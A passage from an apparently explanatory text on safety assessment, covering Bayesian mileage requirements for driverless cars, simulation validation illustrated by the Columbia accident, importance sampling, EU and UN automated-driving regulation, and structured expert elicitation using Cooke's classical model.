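A death in the record greatly increases the mileage required. Even cars a hundred times safer than human drivers would have about a 3% chance of being in a fatal crash within Waymo's 271 million miles. Applied to the human death rate with one death, Zhao and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 435 million for testing alone. The increase comes from a third belief in their model, a lower limit on any car's death rate, which they set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles to allow for events such as a burst tyre. After a death, the sceptic assumes the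 good cars are at that limit, where a death is almost impossible, so the crash counts as strongly as possible against them. Setting the limit at one in 10¹² would reduce the requirement to about 900 million miles, although the limit had no effect on the result for a record without deaths.

The paper also covers software updates. Suppose an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has 90% prior confidence in it, as before. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and the new version needs no testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs around 19 million miles of its own without a death, and at 80% it needs around 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed from the start, because the assessor had direct confidence in the old version's design but knows the new one only by comparison.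 At Waymo's present pace, 19 million miles would take a little over a month and 170 million about ten months. A large fleet might therefore manage with 99% confidence in each update, but not with 80% if updates came monthly.

### Classifiers that fail in two ways

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to machine-learning components, using the example of a monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. As long as the record contains no failures, distinguishing between the two does not change the number of correct decisions required.

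After one failure, it matters a great deal whether the log records the kind of failure. If it records only that the monitor failed, the assessor can regain the lost confidence with a finite number of further correct decisions. If it records that the failure was a false alarm, no number may be enough, because the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor fails only by missing dangers, so a single false alarm proves that this monitor isn't good. Less information leads to a more favourable verdict, which Salako and Muhammad call dangerously optimistic. The assessor can avoid the impasse with evidence that even a good monitor has some minimum rate of each kind of failure.

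The calculation treats a monitor's decisions as independent, although the monitor may make several about the same pedestrian within a second. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that independence is at best an approximation, and their 2025 paper cites earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant effect. They also leave out errors in labelling the log. When the monitor brakes, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so analysts must reconstruct it, often with a simulation.

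### Where the prior confidence comes from

The obvious objection is that θ is itself a judgement. The method guards against every assumption that the assessor did not make, but an inflated θ makes the result too optimistic. Highly regarded assessments have failed before, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

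Zhao and colleagues would estimate θ by counting how many similar past systems, verified in a similar way, proved to be free of safety faults. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that such data are not widely available, and that a long clean record never proves a past product fault-free. They suggest treating such products as having a failure probability close to zero, which still gives useful predictions if it is close enough. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test whether assessment against a standard justifies confidence that software is fault-free, because critical software should fail too rarely to judge the standards by counting failures. Strigini (2023) recommends studying how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong for each kind of system. Where no such history exists, the assessor has to get θ from specialists, whose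 probabilities also need checking.

Strigini and Povyakalo reply to the objection that worst-case reasoning shows how much a prediction depends on the chosen prior. In the driverless car example, the same 69 million miles without a death give 95% confidence to an assessor who began at 90%, 68% to one who began at even odds and 19% to one who began at 10%. The assessor who began at even odds would need about 273 million miles to reach 95%, almost exactly the distance that testing alone requires. A company that presents 69 million miles as sufficient is therefore relying on its evidence about the design to replace about 200 million miles of driving, and a regulator can demand to see that evidence.

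## When a simulation counts as evidence

Much of the evidence about a design comes from simulation. A simulation is a program built on a theory of how the real system behaves, and both the program and the theory may be wrong. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the program solves its equations correctly, whether the equations describe the real system, and how large the error in the prediction could be.

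### From code to prediction

Verification checks the mathematics. Engineers look for programming errors by running the code on problems with known exact answers, then estimate the error that comes from approximation. A program cannot calculate the temperature at every point in a reactor core, so it divides the core into cells and calculates one value for each. Smaller cells reduce the error but take more computing time.

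Suppose engineers simulate how hot a reactor's fuel becomes if the control rods drop late. The simulation gives a peak of 936 °C with cells 40 mm wide, 984 °C with 20 mm cells, and 996 °C with 10 mm cells. The first halving changed the answer by 48 degrees and the second by 12, which fits a method designed to cut its error to a quarter at each halving. Further halvings should add 3 degrees, then 0.75, and so on, for a total of 4, so the exact solution is close to 1,000 °C. If the changes had not shrunk as expected, the engineers would suspect a bug or cells that were still too coarse.

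Validation compares the simulation's predictions with measurements, because even an exact solution is wrong if the equations are wrong. Here the engineers heat fuel rods electrically in a laboratory to up to 800 °C and find that the simulation is typically out by 60 degrees, after allowing for errors in the measurements. They must use measurements that were not used to tune the simulation, since otherwise good agreement may show only that the tuning worked.

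The inputs are uncertain too. The delay before the rods drop varies from one emergency to the next, and its typical variation of a tenth of a second changes the peak by 15 degrees. The engineers also know the rate at which heat passes from fuel to water only to within about 5%, which is worth 20 degrees. To propagate these uncertainties to the prediction, they draw a value for each input at random, run the simulation, repeat this thousands of times and look at the spread of the results. If the errors are independent and the temperature responds roughly in proportion to each input, a short formula gives nearly the same answer:

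√(15² + 20² + 60²) = 65 degrees.

The prediction lies about three standard deviations below the 1,200 °C limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the limit is about one in a thousand. An analyst who left out the 60 degrees of model error would calculate a spread of only 25 degrees and report that the fuel could practically never overheat.

The figure of one in a thousand combines two kinds of uncertainty. The rod delay is aleatory, meaning that it varies from one emergency to the next. The heat-transfer rate and the error in the model are epistemic, meaning that they are unknown, and in this example they are the same in every emergency at this reactor. The figure therefore mostly reflects a chance of slightly under one in a thousand that the true temperature runs at least 200 degrees above the prediction, in which case at least half of all late shutdowns would overheat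 the fuel. It doesn't mean that one late shutdown in a thousand would do so. To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, analysts often run one loop inside another. The outer loop picks values for the epistemic quantities, and the inner loop varies the aleatory ones.

### Outside the tested range

The laboratory rods reached 800 °C, but the prediction is for 1,000 °C. At around 1,000 °C and above, the zirconium that encases nuclear fuel reacts with steam and releases more heat. A simulation without this reaction could match every laboratory measurement and still be wrong about the accident by far more than 60 degrees. The measured error therefore applies only to conditions like those in the laboratory.

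NASA faced this problem during the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used an equation called Crater to estimate the damage from the debris that had hit it. Crater was originally a formula for the pits left by micrometeoroids, and engineers later adapted it to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. It calculates the depth of the damage from the size, density and speed of the debris and the properties of the tile. The tests behind it used ice and foam against single tiles. The largest test pieces were about 3 cubic inches, because nobody expected larger debris to hit the shuttle. The piece that hit Columbia was roughly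 1,200 cubic inches (about 20 litres), or 400 times as large.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the wing's aluminium skin to the heat of re-entry. The Boeing engineers who wrote the analysis discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in the tests with small pieces and ignored a tougher layer at the base of each tile. They concluded that the foam had probably not penetrated the tiles. Boeing still stood behind the analysis after the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*.

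This reasoning assumed that Crater's tendency to overestimate damage held far outside the range where anyone had observed it. Crater predicted serious damage, and if the engineers did not trust the equation for so large a piece, they had no prediction at all. Either way, Crater gave them no reason to think the shuttle was safe.

The foam had in fact hit the leading edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. The engineers had a similar calculation for these panels, based on tests with small pieces of ice. In July 2003 investigators fired foam at a panel and punched a hole in it, which supported their account of the accident (Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003)). The investigation board found that NASA's tools for assessing debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate. Spaceflight Now also reports a finding about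 the shuttle's bolt catchers, which hold on to parts of the explosive bolts when the boosters separate. NASA had certified them by extrapolating from tests on similar devices, without testing the flight hardware. The few that the board tested lacked the required strength.

Evidence from outside the simulation could have settled the question. Spaceflight Now reports that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests by NASA engineers and managers for images of the wing in orbit, and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. NASA never obtained the images. For its own inquiry, the board (2003) commissioned a new model of foam impacts from the Southwest Research Institute, where investigators were also firing debris at tiles and carbon panels. They could therefore compare the model with physical impacts like the one on Columbia.

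### Grading credibility

An assessor rarely has the time or expertise to check every line of a simulation, but can use a grading scheme that sets out what work the developers have done. A widely used scheme comes from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory that relies on simulation partly because it can no longer check its predictions with nuclear explosions. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) divides the work into six elements: the accuracy of the geometry, the accuracy of the physics, the search for programming errors, the estimate of approximation error, validation, and the treatment of uncertainty.

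Each element receives a grade from 0 to 3. The table shows roughly what each grade means for validation and what kind of decision it suits.

| Grade | Evidence from validation | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judgement, with few or no comparisons with measurements | Early exploration, where mistakes cost little |
| 1 | Comparisons that are not directly relevant to the intended use, or that have large or unknown measurement errors | Help with design |
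| 2 | Comparisons for some key quantities, from tests of parts and of assembled systems | Support for a decision to approve the product |
| 3 | Comparisons for all important quantities, under conditions directly relevant to the intended use | Approval that rests on the simulation |

The same code can get different grades for different uses. Crater might have been graded a 1 or a 2 for small pieces of ice, but it would have been graded a 0 for a piece of foam 400 times larger than any in the tests. The weakest element matters more than the average, since excellent geometry does not compensate for missing physics.

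A high grade does not mean that the prediction is accurate. Oberkampf and colleagues state that the grading model does not assess whether predictions are accurate enough for the application, or whether the product meets its requirements. A thoroughly validated simulation may, for example, show that a design is dangerous. The grades are judgements rather than measurements. Rider and Trucano, also at Sandia, describe the grading model as a tool for expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining judgements from specialists. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Model Maturity Assessment and Certification* reports that industry has no agreed measure of how well validated a simulation is, and that engineers are left to ask whether it matches the tests within, say, 10%, and whether the tests resemble the intended use.

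V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' 2018 standard for simulations of medical devices, ties the evidence a simulation needs to the decision it will inform. Engineers first write down the question they want to answer and the simulation's exact role in answering it. They then judge how much the simulation will influence the decision, compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The greater the influence and the more serious the consequences, the stronger the evidence they must provide for each aspect of the simulation's credibility.

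Suppose a company makes a stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open, in twelve sizes. It uses a simulation to find the size under the greatest strain, then tests that size in a laboratory for the equivalent of ten years of heartbeats. The simulation only has to rank the sizes correctly, because the laboratory test will show whether the chosen size breaks. If the company skipped the laboratory test, a broken stent would be just as harmful, but the simulation would be the only evidence that the stents won't break. It would then have to predict the actual strain, and the company would have to compare its predictions with measurements on real stents under realistic loads.

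V&V 40 lets users decide what counts as high influence or a serious consequence. A company that wants to save money therefore has a motive to rate both too low. But the standard requires the company to record its ratings before it gathers the evidence, which gives a regulator specific ratings to dispute.

### Simulating rare failures

Even an accurate simulation needs many runs to estimate the probability of a rare failure. If a system fails with probability p in each run, N independent runs produce about pN failures, with a standard deviation of about √(pN). The relative error in the estimate of p is therefore about 1/√(pN). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100/p runs. For a car that crashes in one encounter in a million, that means simulating about 100 million encounters.

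Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each a correspondingly smaller weight. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 if it does not. A failure in a situation that the simulation produces a thousand times too often counts as a thousandth of a failure. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate equals the true probability in the model, provided that q gives some chance to every situation in which the system can fail.

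In an invented example, one encounter in 10,000 is a hard cut-in, in which another car swerves into the lane just ahead. The car under test crashes in 1% of hard cut-ins and never otherwise, so p is one in a million. The engineers make half of the simulated encounters hard cut-ins. Each of these then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are 10,000 hard cut-ins and about 100 crashes, which gives

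100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001.

The relative error is again about 10%, but the engineers have needed only a five-thousandth of the runs.

The engineers succeeded because they knew where the danger was. Suppose the car also has an unsuspected fault that makes it crash in one ordinary encounter in a million, so the true risk is now about two in a million. The 20,000 runs include only 10,000 ordinary encounters, so there is a 99% chance that the fault never shows up. The engineers then report a risk of one in a million, apparently accurate to within 10%, which is half the true risk. In the other 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, roughly fifty times the true risk. The estimates would average out to the true risk over many repetitions of the study, but a single study will be wrong either way.

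Choosing q is particularly hard for driving because other drivers make thousands of small decisions during a journey. If the simulation altered all of them, each run's weight would be the product of thousands of ratios, and a few runs with enormous weights would dominate the result. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues let the surrounding traffic drive naturally most of the time. They trained a neural network to choose when a nearby car might do something dangerous, and with what probability.

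Nearly every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful and teaches such a network nothing about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tried the resulting method on a real automated car, which drove among simulated vehicles on highway and urban test tracks. They reported that it evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic would have. If the same factors applied to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough.

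Making a simulation faster doesn't correct errors in its model of the world. In the cut-in example, suppose the real brakes respond more slowly than the simulated ones, so that the car crashes in 5% of hard cut-ins. The true risk is then five in a million, but both 20,000 weighted runs and 100 million ordinary ones will give an estimate of about one in a million. Extra runs only narrow the error band around the wrong figure. Poor traffic data can cause the same problem. If hard cut-ins are five times as common on real roads as the engineers assumed, their weights are five times too small.

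The test tracks dealt with part of this problem, since the car had real brakes and tyres. But simulated vehicles reflect no light or radar waves, so the track tests could not show how well the car's sensors would detect real ones. Similarly, testing AI agents on a mock computer network does not establish how they would behave on a real one.

### Rules for automated cars

Regulators of automated driving accept simulation but require other evidence alongside it. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no more risk than manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each type of safety-relevant situation.

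The manufacturer submits its hazard analysis, its test results and an explanation of how the design keeps people safe. The approval authority makes spot checks to confirm that the argument is "understandable and logical" and that the tests cover enough situations. The manufacturer must also pass an audit of how it manages safety, which earns it a certificate valid for up to three years.

Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to create on a track or in traffic. They must state what the simulator can be used for and show that its results agree with physical tests. Simulation alone is not enough for approval, because the authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests. On the track, for example, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. The lane-keeping test must last at least five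 minutes.

Tests on this scale can expose a bad system, but they provide almost no statistical evidence about events as rare as deaths. They are mainly useful for checking the manufacturer's description and its simulator. Claims about rare crashes therefore depend largely on simulation, and the simulator is most useful in the situations where physical measurements are scarcest. To address this, the Commission's rule requires manufacturers to show that the simulator is valid for the particular situation being simulated. The assessor still has to decide how far the simulator's match with physical tests of a crossing cyclist supports its predictions about, for example, a cyclist who falls in heavy rain.

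Until recently, EU law allowed no more than 1,500 registrations a year of each type of fully automated vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since 24 March 2026, prepares for lifting this limit, starting with self-parking cars. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone or anything in their path. The tests include small objects placed behind bends and on ramps.

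The United Nations has gone further towards a full safety case. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the same technical rules under two treaties. Manufacturers must write a safety case consisting of claims, arguments and evidence, which an official authority or a designated assessor reviews (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The evidence must come from simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An amendment proposed shortly before the vote requires them to document the scope and limitations of every simulation tool (GlobalAutoRegs). A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests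 with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs).

The two versions differ in legal status. The version under a 1998 treaty, whose supporters include the United States, China and the EU, entered the UN's register on the day of the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The version under a 1958 treaty was still a draft in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect within about a month of the vote.

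The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle made and approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. A lenient assessment in one country could therefore put an unsafe vehicle on the roads of many. The 1998 treaty has no such mutual recognition. Officials have been drafting common guidance on what evidence the rules require, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a revised version for discussion at a September meeting.

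## Turning expert judgement into probabilities

When neither test records nor a validated simulation covers a case, an assessor has to ask specialists for probabilities. These enter the calculation alongside measured quantities, as the prior confidence θ does in conservative Bayesian inference, so the assessor needs to know how the specialists reached them and how often such specialists are right.

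### Why informal estimates are unreliable

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that people at NASA estimated the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

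Estimates for the main engines alone varied as widely. NASA's managers put the chance of a failure at 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly in the first half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions for one engine, which gives 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

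The managers used history selectively. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. NASA officials dismissed the comparison, arguing that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Yet they cited earlier shuttle flights as evidence of safety, even though hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the boosters. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all.

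Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of a loss within 25 flights was 22%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was 0.025%. A loss within 25 flights was therefore almost 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

Specialists misjudge how much they know even when they lack the motive for optimism that a launch schedule gives managers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 professional studies in which some 320 experts gave 90% intervals for quantities in their own fields. The analysts knew the true values or learned them later. If experts judge their uncertainty correctly, the true value should fall outside their intervals about one time in ten. Colson and Cooke calculated how well each expert's record fitted the stated probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 87 experts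 scored above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and more than half scored below 0.005. On ten questions, the most common number, an expert whose errors lean neither high nor low has to miss about six times to score below 0.005. Some of the low scores may instead come from experts who consistently guessed too high or too low.

### From a vague question to private estimates

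The organisers of an expert elicitation first choose the experts, usually from the scientific literature and colleagues' recommendations. Reputation helps them find people who know the subject, but it is a poor guide to who judges uncertainty well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publication record but not performance.

The organisers then restate the problem as quantities that somebody could measure in principle. For example, they might replace "Is this valve reliable?", which has no definite answer, with "If staff opened this valve 10,000 times at full pressure, how often would it stick for more than a second?", which has one even if nobody ever runs the test. Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal subject for expert judgement, since researchers could measure it in theory but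 not in practice. Experts are unnecessary where a measurement exists, and they may have no predictive skill where the outcome depends heavily on human behaviour.

After testing the questions on a few people, the organisers train the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities. An expert typically gives three values for each quantity, which the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of lying below. The middle value need not be halfway between the other two. For example, an expert may think that a valve will probably stick twice, is very unlikely to stick less than once, but might stick forty times.

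Each expert answers privately before hearing the others. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, experts gave their estimates of future price changes in confidence to an independent facilitator, which reduces the influence of colleagues. A discussion can then reveal that two people understood the question differently or that one knows of a relevant experiment. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) says that individual interviews bring out more of an expert's reasoning, while group sessions are faster. It advises against sending a questionnaire to a long list of people and using whatever comes back.

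### Agreement, anonymous rounds or an average

The organisers often need a single distribution for each quantity. In the Sheffield method, the experts see one another's private estimates and discuss the reasons for them. The facilitator then asks them to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The experts can keep their own views, and the reasons for the final distribution are recorded. But a senior or forceful member can sway the group, and a good result depends on a skilled facilitator.

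The Delphi method keeps the experts apart. Each submits an estimate with reasons, the organisers circulate these without names, and everyone may revise. After several rounds, the organisers average the final estimates. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but the estimates may still converge because people dislike being outliers. Neither method includes testing the experts on questions with known answers, although organisers could add this.

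Organisers can also average the estimates mathematically, and the result depends on whether they average the end points of the experts' intervals or their whole probability distributions. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps some probability near each expert's answer. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Cooke and colleagues report that the experts' middle values averaged 533, whereas the middle value of their averaged distributions was close to the correct answer of 200.

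### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the analysts know the answers or will soon learn them. Figures from an unpublished data set or a forthcoming report work well. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable because specialists do no better on them than other people, and their answers don't predict how they will perform in their own subject.

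An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If a fraction sₖ of the true values falls in interval k over N questions, the mismatch is

T = 2N · Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The calibration score is the chance that an expert with correct probabilities would have a mismatch at least this large. Analysts calculate it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Cooke (2016) stresses in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that the score measures how well the data support an expert's probabilities and is not a pass mark.

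The information score rewards narrow intervals. The analysts set a range for each question and compare the expert's distribution with an even spread over that range. If interval k takes up a fraction rₖ of the range, the score for the question is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

and the analysts average this over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information if the calibration score reaches a chosen cut-off, and zero otherwise.

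Here is an invented example with three experts and ten questions. To keep the arithmetic short, the experts agree on every middle value, which lies at the centre of the range, and differ only in how wide they make their intervals. Ana misses one true value. The others fall five in her lower middle interval and four in her upper one, so

T = 2 × [5 ln(5/4.5) + 4 ln(4/4.5) + 1 ln(1/0.5)] ≈ 1.5,

which gives a calibration score of 0.68.

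| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | 90% interval as share of range | Information | Product | Weight with cut-off at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 60% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 38% |
| Ben | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 30% | 0.79 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 10% | 1.76 | 0.02 | 0 |

Ben overtakes Ana because he is nearly as well calibrated and much more precise. Carla is the most precise, but half the true values lie outside her intervals, and her high information score does not make up for that. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla put the chance that a valve fails at 10%, 2% and 0.1%. Equal weights produce a combined estimate of 4%. Performance weights raise it to 5%, because Carla's overconfident estimate, which made the valve look safer, counts for less.

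The analysts try different cut-offs, score each resulting mixture on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keep the one that scores best. Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which only two of nine experts received any weight. The experts' calibration scores, based on 13 questions, ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The mixture of those two scored 0.93, compared with 0.044 for a mixture that weighted all nine equally.

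### Does the weighting work on new questions?

A mixture chosen for its score on certain questions will naturally do well on them, so analysts need to test it on others. They can seldom wait for the true answers to the questions they care about, so they hold back some of the calibration questions instead. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. They averaged the results over every such split, of which a study with ten questions has 45. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good.

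Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested whether performance weights work on questions that were not used to set them. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing a question gives more weight to the experts who answered it badly.

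Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their mixture correctly gives heads 50%. But if an analyst removes one tail and predicts it from the other nine tosses, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the mixture gives tails only 32%. Cooke instead split the questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

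A mixture can win these comparisons and still be poorly calibrated. In a study labelled "Soil", performance weights won both comparisons, but neither method achieved a calibration score above 0.001 on either half. The choice of measure also matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises Cooke's earlier comparisons for using the same product of calibration and information that determines the weights. This objection still applies when some questions are held back for testing.

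Cooke and colleagues extended the held-back test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42. Performance weights had a lower average calibration score on new questions (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights), but they did better overall because their intervals were narrower. That trade-off suits an engineer who must choose between designs. It is less clearly good for a safety assessor, who worries most about the true value falling outside the interval.

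In the same paper, Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts differ in skill. They created artificial experts by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, and repeated this 1,000 times for each study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

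This is evidence that some experts are consistently better than others, but it is weaker evidence that ten questions give each expert the right weight. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Ten questions can still identify a very bad expert, since the best and worst calibration scores in the 33 studies typically differed by a factor of 890,000, but they cannot reliably rank the good ones. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues found seven experts whose share of the total weight swung between none and all of it depending on which 13 of the 16 questions they used.

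The calibration score also assumes that the questions are independent. If five of them concern food prices in the same year, one unexpected drought can make an expert miss all five. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated such cases and found that a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts could reject up to 68%. In three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

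If the ten questions in the invented example counted as only six, Carla's calibration score would rise from 0.014 to 0.09, which is above the cut-off. The same correction would raise a score of 0.005 to about 0.05. More than half of Colson and Cooke's experts scored below 0.005, so the evidence of overconfidence would be weaker but would not disappear.

### Elicited probabilities in nuclear safety

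According to Colson and Cooke, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise expert judgement in 1975 and found large differences between experts. Its 1990 study, NUREG-1150, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear power stations. Analysts could estimate how often pumps and valves fail from operating records, but they had far less evidence about events inside a melting reactor, such as the pressure at which the containment building would give way. The Commission assembled panels of experts on these questions, trained them in probability and had them discuss the evidence. Interviewers then questioned each expert separately. The analysts averaged the experts' probability distributions with equal weights, then ran the risk calculation repeatedly with values drawn at random from the averaged distributions.

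An invented example shows how much can depend on one person. Suppose operating records imply that a reactor's core will melt once in 20,000 years. Three experts put the chance that the containment then fails early at 1%, 5% and 30%. The average is 12%, so the estimated frequency of a large release is

0.00005 × 0.12 = 0.000006 per year.

Without the third expert, the average is 3% and the frequency is a quarter as high. The third expert may be the only one who has noticed a real danger, or may have misunderstood the question, and the average does not show which.

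In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard in the eastern United States reached very different averages, partly because one expert had an unusual view of how the ground would shake. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published a procedure in which experts may first argue for their own models but must then evaluate every credible model, including those of their rivals. An integrator takes responsibility for a distribution that represents the views of the informed technical community, and reviewers follow the work. The procedure has four levels, and the higher ones, which suit critical facilities, involve more experts and formal workshops. This makes it more likely that somebody discovers why one estimate differs from the rest, but it is expensive and still does not score the experts on questions with known answers.

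Some nuclear questions allow such scoring. American and European authorities ran a joint study of how radioactive material spreads through the air after an accident, and its experts answered 23 calibration questions. Cooke told Nane and Hanea, in *Building on Foundations*, that the nuclear studies of the 1990s did the most to develop methods for asking experts how one uncertain quantity depends on another.

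### Events without precedent

Calibration questions must have known answers, so they mostly concern things that people have measured. A specialist may be well calibrated on how far smoke travels and still misjudge how a containment building behaves in a meltdown, because a mechanism that didn't matter in the measurements becomes important. Weapon designers who can no longer test their designs face the same difficulty, as do people who forecast the effects of advanced AI. If experts' skill on trivia does not carry over to their own field, it is risky to assume that their skill on routine questions carries over to unprecedented ones. The shuffling test cannot show whether it does, since all 580 of its questions had known answers.

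The usual scores also don't measure how well experts judge very small probabilities. They show whether about 5% of true values lie below an expert's lowest figure, but a safety case may need the probability of an event that happens once in a thousand demands. No panel has a long enough record to test such judgements. By the 3/p rule from reliability testing, an assessor would need about 3,000 independent events that the expert rated "one in a thousand", none of which occurred, to show with 95% confidence that such events are as rare as the expert says.

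Overconfident experts lead assessors to put too much confidence in a safety case's conclusions. In the driverless-car example, the assessor's final confidence of 95% depends on the specialists' 90% prior confidence. If those specialists are right only half the time when they feel that sure, the final confidence should be 68%.

Consulting more experts helps less than it seems to, because people who attended the same courses and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson found something similar in separately written programs, which failed together more often than chance would explain. If the errors of n equally good experts have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

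n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than two.

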